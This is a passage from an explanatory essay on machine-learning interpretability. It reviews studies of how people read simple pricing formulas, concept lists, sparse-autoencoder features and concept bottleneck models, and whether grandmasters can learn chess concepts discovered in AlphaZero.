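The formula did help the researchers find the flaw. They designed the odd apartments after seeing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. They had time, and they were looking for faults in the model rather than trying to price an apartment. Readable models may therefore be more useful to someone who inspects them before use than to someone who relies on them for case after case. The study also tested only one kind of model, and its participants were laypeople, whereas an estate agent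 might have noticed the third bathroom immediately.

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability as a person's ability to reach the model's outputs through their own reasoning. By that standard, the short formula was the most interpretable model in the experiment. This ability is useful, but a bank that wanted its officers to catch errors would need to test separately whether they could.

### How many concepts a reader can use

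People struggled with the longer formula even though it had only eight features. Explanations of image classifiers can be much longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the prediction "bedroom" is a weighted sum of 37 concepts, with weights from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower.

They tested such explanations on 125 people. With a list of 8 concepts, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image on average, and with 32 they recognised 56.8%. Most participants wanted no more than 32, which the researchers treat as an upper limit. That limit seems too high, since people missed over two fifths of the concepts with a list of 32. The bird model described earlier has 112 concepts, and Steerling has tens of thousands. A reader could follow such a model only if few concepts mattered to each prediction.

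Short lists of concepts didn't help much either. Participants who saw explanations with 8 concepts predicted the classifier's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for participants who saw example images. Individual scores varied by 24 to 30 points around these averages, so the 4.8-point gap is weak evidence that the concepts helped.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether readers would learn something true from these lists. One explanation for "bathroom" listed a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on an image network's activations, all five objects were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network that recognises bathrooms more easily than toilets probably doesn't find the toilet first and infer the bathroom from it, though a reader would naturally suppose that it does.

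The explanations also depended on which labelled photographs the researchers used to produce them. For the same classifier, the concepts for a hockey arena included an ice rink and a goal with one collection, but were a plaything and a road with another. This problem affects post-hoc explanations in particular, because a concept bottleneck model computes its answer from the listed concepts.

### Recognising a concept without a name

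A person may be able to recognise what a feature responds to even when no short name fits it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this with features from sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. They looked at five snippets of text, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick out the one that did not. They were right 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% when the four snippets activated the feature most strongly.

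A third of the features scored above 80%, but one in seven scored below 30%. The raters were the researchers themselves, who knew more about such features than most readers would. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two raters' scores were closely correlated (0.87).

This test shows that people can see a pattern in many features, but not that they can use those patterns to predict the language model's behavior. Paulo and Belrose mention a much harder test, in which a person or a language model would predict the features' values and the original model would continue from those predictions instead of the real values. That would turn the features into something like a concept bottleneck. Their own earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

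### What correcting a concept asks of a person

Knab and colleagues list correction by users as one of the main advantages of concept bottleneck models. They add that the two-step structure lets engineers tell whether a mistake came from detecting the concepts or from reasoning with them.

Correcting a concept fixes only the first kind of mistake. The odd apartment did have three bathrooms, and the fault was in the $350,000 weight. A user could have lowered the predicted price by telling the model there was one bathroom, but this would have meant entering a false number to make up for a bad weight. Instead, the user has to overrule the prediction or get somebody to change the weight.

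When the model detects a concept wrongly, the user has to notice the wrong value and know the right one. The simulated expert in Koh and colleagues' experiments always knew the right value. A real person's corrections help only if she is more reliable than the model on the concepts she changes, which is a high standard when the model is good. Their joint bird model got three or four of its 112 concepts wrong per photograph. Suppose a birdwatcher judges each concept correctly 95% of the time and replaces the model's value whenever she disagrees. The final values are then all her own judgements, and about 5.6 of them will be wrong, which is more than the model got wrong without her.

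She could avoid this by changing only the values she was sure about. If she checked ten concepts that the model often gets wrong and judged nearly all of them correctly, she would probably improve the list. The benefit of corrections therefore depends on both the model and how well people know their own limits. The participants who missed more than a quarter of the concepts in a list of eight were laypeople looking at ordinary scenes, and a radiologist would presumably do better with a knee. But a screen full of scores beside the x-ray could make even a radiologist less attentive to it, as happened to people with the apartments.

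### Teaching grandmasters concepts from a chess program

People may also learn something from a model that they can use without it. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had seen the short formula gave estimates closer to the model's price even before they saw its prediction for that apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the weights from earlier examples. But that formula used familiar concepts, bathrooms and floor area, while other models may use concepts that people don't have yet.

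Barbiero and colleagues describe a concept as a link between a symbol and a set of examples. People can convey "red" by using the word or by pointing at red things, but they can convey a concept that has no word only through examples. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used examples to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human knowledge and plays at a superhuman level.

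AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation that it preferred in a position and some that it rejected, and recorded the network's activations after each move. They then searched for a list of numbers, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and rejected continuations, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Such a v measures something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured a v with few non-zero entries, so that it would represent one concept rather than several.

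Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

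Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, with each working on three or four. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles that involved the same concepts. Each test had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

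| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but most of the gain came from the first two. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small and would put the average about seven standard errors above zero. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts is at least 0.32, so the average is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The improvement is probably still real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

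The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, so the second set may have been easier. They acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they think players of this strength do so anyway. A comparison group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers made this comparison only with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from positions that involved the concept than from random ones. Because few players are this strong and each puzzle takes a lot of time, they chose to cover more concepts instead of adding a comparison group. They call the result a proof of concept.

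Such a concept can be hard to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice. The researchers say the plans often improve the placement of pieces and exploit weaknesses, but they admit that it isn't obvious what makes these examples a single concept. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

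The test counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it again measured how well people could predict a model, though in new positions and without seeing its formula. Predicting AlphaZero is a reasonable stand-in for playing well because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, whereas agreeing with the model about apartments with three bathrooms was a mistake. Testing whether the grandmasters had become better players would require examining their games, or positions where AlphaZero's usual plan fails.

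The chess result is mildly encouraging for imitative generalization, which would fail if people couldn't learn a machine's concepts. At least some concepts that are rare in human play seem learnable from a handful of examples. But the first filter had removed nearly all the candidates, and the learners were among the best players in the world, so the result gives little idea of how many such concepts other people could learn.
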